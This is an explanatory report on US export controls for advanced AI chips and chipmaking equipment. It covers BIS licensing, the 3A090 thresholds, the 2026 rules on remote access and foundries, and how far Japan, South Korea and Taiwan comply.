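# US export controls on semiconductors and the compliance of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

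## How chip export controls work and what full compliance would mean

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has used these controls to keep the most capable AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

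Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make many of these goods. US law covers some of their sales, and the US government has also pressed their governments to adopt their own rules, with partial success. In December 2026 the MATCH Act, a bill that would give the allies a deadline, was pending in Congress.

### BIS and the 2018 Act

The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury administers sanctions, and Commerce, through BIS, controls dual-use goods and some military items, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The statute behind Commerce's controls lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept them in force by declaring a national emergency until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

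Under the Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the President controls exports of items subject to US jurisdiction "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". The Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary can also require licenses, attach conditions to them and revoke them. Goods made abroad can also fall under US jurisdiction, chiefly through the foreign direct product rule, which applies when they were made with US technology or equipment.

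In the Act's statement of policy, Congress calls multilateral controls the "most effective" kind and acknowledges that unilateral ones generally work less well when buyers can easily find the same item elsewhere. The Act also requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation in imposing consistent controls.

### What happens to a license application

A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS for a license, free of charge. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to check the application and then decide it, return it or refer it to other departments, mainly Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if one doesn't respond, BIS assumes it has no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee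 decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. BIS must resolve every application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days.

An application can take longer than that limit because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to supply information, checks on a buyer abroad or seeks assurances from a foreign government. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that processing slowed on average over those eighteen months, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. If BIS intends to deny an application, it must tell the applicant why. The applicant then has 20 days to respond and, once the denial is final, 45 days to appeal.

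For most exporters, the review policy matters more than the timetable. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the item, the buyer and the use without presuming an outcome. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. A policy of denial is stricter still, because the government states in advance that it will refuse. A license requirement combined with either of the last two policies is close to a ban, even though the law refers only to a license.

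In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from the United States to China with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of success. The presumption of denial remained for the same chips shipped to China from a third country.

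### Who makes an AI chip

Chipmaking starts with design, where American companies lead. Nvidia and AMD design the processors that train and run large AI models, and their engineers use design software from other American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys.

To make a chip, a factory needs machines that deposit, print, etch and inspect layers of material a few to a few hundred atoms thick. The United States is also strong here, with Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but it does not make every machine a factory needs. Japan has Tokyo Electron and several specialist toolmakers. The Netherlands has ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and are essential for making cutting-edge AI chips.

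Most fabrication takes place in Taiwan. TSMC, the world's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces the main processors of Nvidia and AMD. Samsung in South Korea is one of very few alternatives.

An AI processor also needs to get data very quickly, so it uses high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and the American firm Micron makes the rest. The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does much of the packaging, and contractors such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States do some of the rest.

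A US ban that bound only American companies would leave China's chipmakers free to seek Dutch and Japanese machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese fabrication. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also concludes that the United States does not control all the chokepoints its strategy requires. It cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer. At each crossing, a government could stop the shipment, and it is often a government other than that of the United States.

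### Four kinds of control

CSIS sorts the US controls that bear on AI chips into four kinds, according to what triggers them.

A list-based control depends on what the item is. BIS gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which exporters use to determine which destinations need a license. In October 2022 BIS created four new ECCNs for advanced chips and related equipment and software.

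An end-user control depends on who receives the item. The main instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations to which specified exports need a license. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is on it. BIS advises exporters that license applications involving a listed company most commonly face a presumption of denial, though its *Entity List FAQs* (2025) caution that some entries cover a narrower range of goods.

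An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, so it can apply to goods that are not on any control list. Since October 2022, for example, exporters have needed a license to send otherwise uncontrolled items to China for making advanced-node chips, which are produced with the finest manufacturing processes.

A services control applies to help rather than goods. An American engineer who maintains a machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory needs a license, even if the machine and every spare part are foreign. US controls on this kind of help had traditionally concerned weapons of mass destruction. BIS stretched them to cover chipmaking by reasoning that support for advanced chip production in China could amount to support for such weapons.

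Allied governments do not accept that reasoning, and their own controls are narrower in some respects. CSIS found that, as of early 2025, the allies it surveyed could all put chips and chipmaking equipment on a national control list, but their end-use controls mostly covered only weapons of mass destruction and military uses. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could restrict named buyers, but under narrower powers than those behind the Entity List, and none had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies in the way Washington had.

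### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most of those allied systems grew out of international agreements. In 1949 the United States and its main European allies set up a committee, known as COCOM, to coordinate restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc, and a sister committee for China followed in 1952. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress made compliance with US export controls a condition of American foreign aid in 1951.

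COCOM's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and then apply those lists through their own laws. Adding an item requires every member's consent, so Russia, which is a member, can block any proposal. Members can usually add items only once a year, and CSIS estimates that the process takes up to three years even when it goes well. The founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state, such as those the United States wanted for China.

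A new Wassenaar control would therefore have needed Russia's agreement, and it would not have named China. In October 2022 the United States acted alone, then began persuading allies to follow. Like-minded governments have since worked informally on items outside the agreed lists, an approach that CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". It has no common rules, and each government decides what to adopt and when.

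The US measures came in the following order.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Update of those controls |
| December 2024 | Two further rules, with 140 additions to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule and Foundry Due Diligence Rule |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule |
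| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule |
| January 2026 | New review policy for some chip exports to China |
| November 2026 | BIS extends the Affiliates Rule suspension to January 10, 2027, issues a rule on remote access to chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

Washington has not tightened its rules steadily. During trade talks with Beijing, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension's extension to a truce under which China also suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. Allies that match US controls may therefore find that Washington gives up those controls in trade negotiations a few months later.

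### The three parts of full compliance

When American officials ask whether an ally complies, they may mean whether its companies obey the US rules that apply to them, whether its government has adopted equivalent rules, or whether anyone enforces both sets of rules well enough to keep restricted goods from reaching their destination. Full compliance means all three.

Compliance can be hard for foreign companies because they may not realize that US law applies to them. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software to Huawei. Miller & Chevalier explain that the subsidiaries' plants used equipment derived from US technology, which was enough to trigger the foreign direct product rule. BIS found that Bosch's small US export compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with that rule when it appeared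 in 2020.

Governments are responsible for adopting equivalent law, and whether they have done so depends on how equivalence is defined. For one exemption from its own controls, BIS requires that the other country include the item on its control list and apply the same license review policy. A government that lists the right machine but approves most sales of it would fail this test. The test also leaves out other kinds of US restrictions. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal then taking shape with the Netherlands and Japan had no controls on their citizens' services to advanced Chinese factories and no counterpart to the Entity List. Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling products that their American competitors could not.

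A country can meet one part of the standard and fail another, as happened in the months after that testimony. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Until then, a toolmaker in either country could obey every US rule that applied to it and still ship machines that its own government had already decided to restrict. According to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of that rise may reflect ordinary growth in China's chip industry, but the timing fits stockpiling before the controls took effect.

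Goods can also get past export controls without anyone breaking the law. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licenses for exports of certain chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the requirement did not apply. Stricter enforcement in Japan would not have prevented this, because Japanese law had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

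Even where US law applies, enforcement often comes late. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment assembled in South Korea and shipped without a license to a customer that BIS had put on the Entity List. The penalty was the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales, so about $126 million of equipment had already shipped. BIS has asked for an extra $215 million for 2027, which Miller & Chevalier expect would more than double its enforcement staff. Those agents enforce American law, so Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese officials would still have to check shipments against their own laws.

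## The US rules on advanced chips

The US chip rules are based on one entry in the control list, ECCN 3A090. An exporter checks whether a chip meets the entry's technical thresholds, then checks where the chip is going and who will use it. BIS has rewritten the thresholds and the rules on destinations and users several times since October 2022. The latest version, from November 2026, also covers data centers that rent out computing power and the foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers.

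### What ECCN 3A090 covers

The entry relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in the calculation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps TPP from depending much on which length the manufacturer chooses to quote.

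Nvidia advertises a peak speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the H100, an AI processor launched in 2022. The chip reaches that speed with sparsity, a technique that lets it skip some calculations involving zeros. BIS counts speed without sparsity, which is half the advertised figure, or 1,979. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and a table in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same value. The chip runs about half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but that speed is multiplied by 16 instead of 8, so the TPP is practically the same.

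The October 2022 version of 3A090 combined a performance threshold with a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the new measure was meant to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining a larger number of small ones.

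The entry now has three paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter |

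The H100 falls under 3A090.a because its TPP is more than three times the main threshold. Its area is 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 19. Paragraphs (a) and (b) exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as phone processors and the chips in most personal computers.

BIS added the memory paragraph, (c), in December 2024 through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the package as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. Paragraph (c) covers memory sold separately, while memory packaged with a processor counts as part of that processor. Most of this memory comes from South Korea,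 so the control depends on companies there following a US rule.

### Which buyers need a license

Exporters need a license to send a 3A090 chip only to certain destinations. The October 2023 rules covered about 45, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which includes China. It applied a presumption of approval for most buyers in the other destinations.

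Under the same rules, whether an exporter needs a license also depends on where the buyer has its headquarters. An exporter needs a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo, just as it would to supply the head office in Shenzhen. Without this test, Chinese companies could have bought the chips through their foreign branches.

Some exporters became unsure whether the headquarters test still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which had altered the same regulations. For about a year, foreign companies that wanted to comply had reason to doubt what one of the most important US rules required, until BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, that the test remained in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the test applies wherever the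 subsidiary is located.

### The January 2026 exception for the H200

A chip qualifies for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 only if it has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the processor can read and write its memory, and it often limits how fast a large AI model can run.

The table applies the two limits to four chips. The TPP values come from the National Law Review article, and the bandwidths come from the manufacturers.

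| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | about 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 54,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor, with more and faster memory. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the next generation of Nvidia processors, and exceeds both limits. The MI325X is less than 1% under the TPP limit. BIS names it and the H200 as examples of eligible chips, and probably set the limit with the MI325X in mind.

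A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Nvidia therefore cannot expect the same treatment for a new, slower Blackwell chip designed to fit under the limits, though it might have under earlier rules.

Other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers.

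For chips sent to China, the buyer must also screen its own customers, keep the facility secure and prevent unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Sales to military users remain prohibited.

An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave, to confirm that they perform as the exporter claims. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan must go to the United States first to qualify.

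### The licensing records

BIS does not normally disclose its licensing decisions. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish some of them. The records show that the Commerce Department approved exports of about 879,000 advanced AI chips, including the H200 and the MI325X, to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, which relies on a Reuters report. Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on a Defense Department list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

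It is unclear how many of the chips reached China. A license allows a sale but does not require it, so exporters could have shipped at most 879,000 chips under these approvals. The cap on shipments may lower that maximum. If it applied to all these licenses, exporters could ship all 879,000 chips only after US customers had received about 1.76 million of the same products.

Even so, the approvals show that the January rule changed practice as well as the wording of the review policy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review before granting them. The published totals don't include the reasoning behind each decision, so they can't show whether it did. They do show that officials were willing to approve sales on a very large scale, including to companies that another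 US department had singled out as a military concern.

### Renting chips outside China

While these approvals were going through, Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. The October 2023 rules restricted the export of chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but did not expressly mention companies that used chips over the internet without owning them. Data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of AI chips in the following years, and the National Law Review article attributes much of that demand to Chinese customers.

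BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed at this business, took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applied immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still revise it. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

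Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The total is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 B200s. This is a low threshold, because companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of chips. Tencent's approval to import 150,000 chips into China covers about 200 times the number of H100s that would trigger the control abroad.

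BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centers, meaning sites that share work over a physical or digital connection, so an operator can't avoid the control by dividing the chips among several buildings. BIS also counts indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer outside China that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

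Under the rule, a company that sells chips to a data center must obtain the results of the data center's own checks on its clients, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule still applies after delivery, so a data center that later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs authorization at that point. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license.

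BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the business outright. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for shoppers and social media users. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

The control leaves some gaps. It applies to exports, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data center inside the United States. The threshold applies to one data center or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers, although this would make it harder to train a large model.

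BIS also claims that part of the restriction has applied since 2023, because the words "for an entity" already covered data centers whose main remote user was a Chinese company with more than half of the computing power. It advises anyone who broke the rule under that reading to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier data centers significant but contestable. The objection is persuasive because many companies had read the 2023 wording more narrowly. A data center operator in Japan or South Korea that took legal advice in 2024 may now face US penalties for a contract it believed was lawful.

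The rule has already affected some contracts. The Korea JoongAng Daily, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of large AI models, canceled a $150 million agreement to rent Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the restrictions would set back companies across China and could slow the next generation of models in the short term. Tencent has an interest in seeing the rule relaxed, so his statement is weaker evidence of the rule's effects than the canceled contract.

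### Five more countries, and the United Arab Emirates

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk that buyers there will divert the chips to China unacceptably high. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

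Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American-owned data center in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this license, while one with a Malaysian, Japanese or Korean owner would need it. The separate control on remote access applies to all of these owners.

The Commerce Department can add countries to the list. It also warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system. The warning is general, so it could in principle apply to an ally.

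Law firms describe the rule's effect on the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight lists it with the five named countries as a destination with a new license requirement, but BIS names only the five in its own summary of the rule.

The UAE's license requirement is older, as the country was among the destinations covered in October 2023. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favorable group but kept the requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for government agencies and approved companies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved companies, which include several American technology firms and, for an initial 270 days, the Emirati AI company G42. A&O Shearman reads the November rule as continuing the July arrangement, with a presumption that license applications will be approved. This reading fits the history better,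 but the two descriptions lead to the same result in practice, since an exporter needs a license unless its customer is on the approved list.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. That rule would have required a license for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different exemptions. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan were all in the most favored tier. The rule would also have controlled the export of model weights, the numbers set during an AI model's training.

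The United States kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A controlled chip made in Taiwan therefore remains under US jurisdiction after a foreign company builds it into a server, wherever that company is. Without this provision, much of the November rule would be hard to apply, because most AI chips and many of the servers containing them are made abroad.

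### The foundry presumption

All of these controls depend on someone knowing what a chip can do, and a foundry often doesn't. It receives a design, makes the dies (the individual pieces of silicon) and may send them to another company for packaging. A customer can misrepresent who the chip is for, as happened with the TSMC dies that reached Huawei. A customer can also order several modest dies and have a packager combine them into one powerful processor.

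In January 2025 BIS made foundries and packagers responsible for this risk. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, requires foundries to presume that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) they make with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or finer falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. A foundry then needs a license wherever 3A090.a chips need one, unless it can show that the presumption is wrong.

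The presumption covers far more chips than the 3A090 thresholds do. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), chipmakers have used these processes for about ten years, and the resulting chips are in phones, televisions and cars. Most of these products are unrelated to AI data centers, so the ways of rebutting the presumption matter a great deal to foundries.

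One way is for the foundry to rely on the chip designer's statement that the chip is not a 3A090.a product, which it can do if BIS recognizes the designer as approved or authorized. BIS clears approved designers individually. According to Holland & Knight, authorized status is open only to designers from Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. Israeli designers do not qualify and need individual approval, even though Israel is a close US partner.

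Smaller designers without either status relied on a check of the finished chip. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes two ways to do this. The foundry could verify the chip itself, or one of 24 packaging companies on a BIS list could package it and confirm that it had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion. A transistor count is a crude guide to computing power, but a packager can estimate it from the size of the dies and the process used, without relying on the designer's description.

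Under the November rule, foundries and packagers can no longer use either check if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China, or in one of the five newly listed countries. The designer must instead have approved or authorized status, and a Chinese company cannot obtain authorized status.

BIS also added a license requirement, whatever the destination, for 3A090.a chips from designers with neither status. A foundry therefore can't avoid it by delivering a Chinese designer's chip to a buyer in a country where the delivery would otherwise need no license.

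Suppose a Chinese phone company designs a processor with 20 billion transistors and TSMC makes it with a 3-nanometer process. TSMC must presume that the processor is an AI chip. Before November 19, TSMC could deliver it without a license if an approved packager confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That confirmation no longer has any legal effect, so TSMC must apply for a license even if everyone involved agrees that the chip will go into a phone.

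The new rule's purpose has been described as closing a route through Southeast Asia. A Chinese investor could set up a front company there, keep each design under the transistor limit and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the chips. The rule blocks that route, but it also puts the same restrictions on honest designers in Singapore or Malaysia. They can seek approval, but a small company may not have time to wait for it.

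### The first effects on Samsung, TSMC and Korean packagers

Within days of the rule's release, TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers that they were pausing some deliveries while they applied for licenses, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The newspaper cited several people briefed on the matter. The pause extended to consumer electronics. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, but the newspaper did not establish that shipments to any particular one of them had stopped. TSMC did not respond to a request for comment and Samsung declined to comment, according to World Journal's *傳美出口管制新規衝擊 台積電、三星暫停部分對中晶片出貨*.

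TSMC may also have held shipments to designers outside China while it reviewed whether they complied. The Vanguard USA attributes this to Nikkei Asia, but took the report from the technology site Tom's Hardware. This evidence is weaker because it has passed through two other outlets and relies on an unnamed source. The report is still plausible, because the rule tests a designer's location and its ultimate parent separately, so TSMC would have to check the ownership of many customers it had previously cleared on other grounds.

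If the reports are accurate, the two foundries obeyed the new US rule almost at once, with no new law in South Korea or Taiwan. Both companies depend on American equipment and customers, so a dispute with BIS would be risky for either. This is good evidence for the first part of full compliance, that allied firms follow the US rules that apply to them. It is weak evidence on whether their governments would adopt such a rule themselves.

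How long the disruption lasts depends on licensing. An industry insider told the Financial Times that Commerce would probably approve licenses for phone chips, but that the process could seriously delay manufacturing. According to A&O Shearman's summary, however, BIS presumes denial for advanced chips going to China, except for products eligible under the January rule. That exception covers only exports from the United States. If the same policy applies to phone chips shipped from Taiwan or South Korea, officials will have to override that presumption for each license they approve.

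Six of the 24 packaging companies on the BIS list are Korean: Samsung Electronics, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Being listed made them attractive to small designers without approved status, who could use them to get chips out quickly. Designers in China and Southeast Asia can no longer do this, and 이 reports concern that both Samsung's foundry and the packaging companies will suffer. Customers in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and most of Europe still can. The damage will depend on how much of each packager's business came from the restricted countries, and on how quickly BIS approves designers there.

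## The US rules on chipmaking equipment and their reach abroad

BIS also restricts the machines, parts and technical help that Chinese chip factories buy, because restrictions on finished chips would matter less if those factories could make equally good ones. Whether a sale needs a US license depends on the machine, the factory, the buyer, the people who arrange the deal and where the machine ships from. Since December 2024 BIS has claimed authority over a wide range of foreign-made equipment, but it exempts shipments from 33 countries. These include Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

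### The machines on the control list

The ECCNs for chipmaking machines begin with 3B, where 3 stands for electronics and B for production and test equipment. The strictest controls apply to a short list of paragraphs within 3B001 and 3B002. These paragraphs cover advanced machines for etching, deposition and lithography, along with machines that inspect the masks for EUV lithography (a mask carries the pattern that the machine prints). An exporter needs a license to send these machines to Macau or any D:5 country, including China, even if the buyer makes only simple chips.

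Other 3B codes cover less advanced equipment. ECCN 3B993 includes some older immersion lithography machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. ECCNs 3B991 and 3B992 cover ordinary equipment for making and testing chips, which exporters can usually ship to China without a license unless the buyer makes advanced chips or is on the Entity List.

### What counts as an advanced chip factory

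The first broad controls BIS issued, in October 2022, combined the list of machines with restrictions on supplying factories that make three types of advanced chip (BIS, 2023). The regulations call these chips advanced-node integrated circuits and define each type separately.

| Type of chip | Advanced if it has |
|---|---|
| Logic | A non-planar transistor design, or a 16/14-nanometer process or finer |
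| NAND memory | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM | A memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometers, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon instead of lying flat on it like planar ones, so manufacturers can pack them more tightly. NAND is the memory that stores files in phones and data centers, and manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking more layers. The tests for logic and NAND have not changed since October 2022, when Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues set them out for their law firm's clients in *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022).

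DRAM is a computer's working memory, and the high-bandwidth memory in AI processors consists of stacked DRAM chips. The 2022 test for advanced DRAM set a limit of 18 nanometers on the spacing of the chip's features. BIS later replaced it with measures that an outsider can check more easily on a finished chip, then revised them in January 2025 in the same document as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. One measure is density. A 16-gigabit DRAM chip with an area of 70 square millimeters has a density of about 0.23 gigabits per square millimeter, so it counts as advanced. Another is a limit on through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between stacked chips, which is aimed at high-bandwidth memory.

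If a factory in China makes any of these chips, an exporter needs a license to send it anything under US jurisdiction for developing or producing chips, according to the February 2025 version of BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “Advanced-Node Integrated Circuits,” and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment End Use Controls*. This applies even to a pump or valve that appears on no control list. An exporter that doesn't know whether a factory makes advanced chips still needs a license for chipmaking equipment and for the related materials, software and technology on the control list.

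The same regulation requires exporters to get a license before sending China's own toolmakers any item on the control list for use in developing or producing chipmaking equipment. The requirement also covers indirect supply, so an American company would need a license to send a controlled part to a workshop in Malaysia that will build it into a component for a Chinese toolmaker. The restrictions on advanced factories do not apply to factories that only package, assemble or test chips, provided their work does not change the chips' technology level.

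BIS presumes denial of license applications for Chinese-owned factories. It presumes approval for factories in China owned by Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and other companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally. Some of these factories also received validated end user status, which let them import specified US goods without a license for each shipment.

BIS reviews a license application case by case if a foreign-made item does the same job and doesn't need a license under this regulation. In effect, BIS concedes that refusing an American sale achieves little when the factory can buy an equivalent elsewhere. American toolmakers can therefore cite gaps in allied controls when they apply for licenses.

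### Buyers on the Entity List

Parts of the December 2024 package apply worldwide, so Blank Rome's *BIS Issues Significant New Round of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) advised companies throughout the chip industry to pay attention to it, wherever they are based.

In that package, BIS marked the Entity List entries of some Chinese chipmakers with "footnote 5". An ordinary entry restricts goods that are already under US jurisdiction. Footnote 5 extends that jurisdiction to certain foreign-made equipment when the listed company buys, receives or will use it, or acts as an intermediary in the sale. To avoid overlapping license requirements, BIS exempts supplies to footnote 5 companies from the rules on advanced factories and applies the Entity List rules instead.

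### What Americans may not do for Chinese factories

Some equipment remains outside US jurisdiction, so BIS restricts what "US persons" can do with it. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized in the United States, and anyone physically in the country. US persons need a license to authorize shipments of restricted equipment, deliver it, or service it, including maintenance and repair. According to an earlier summary in National Law Review, clerical work, such as preparing the financial documents for a shipment, is not covered unless the person knows of a violation.

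US persons need a license for any delivery of machines on the short list to Macau or a D:5 country "regardless of end use or end user", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. For other supplies, the restriction depends on what the factory makes. As with goods, US persons still need a license if they don't know whether a Chinese company's factory makes advanced chips.

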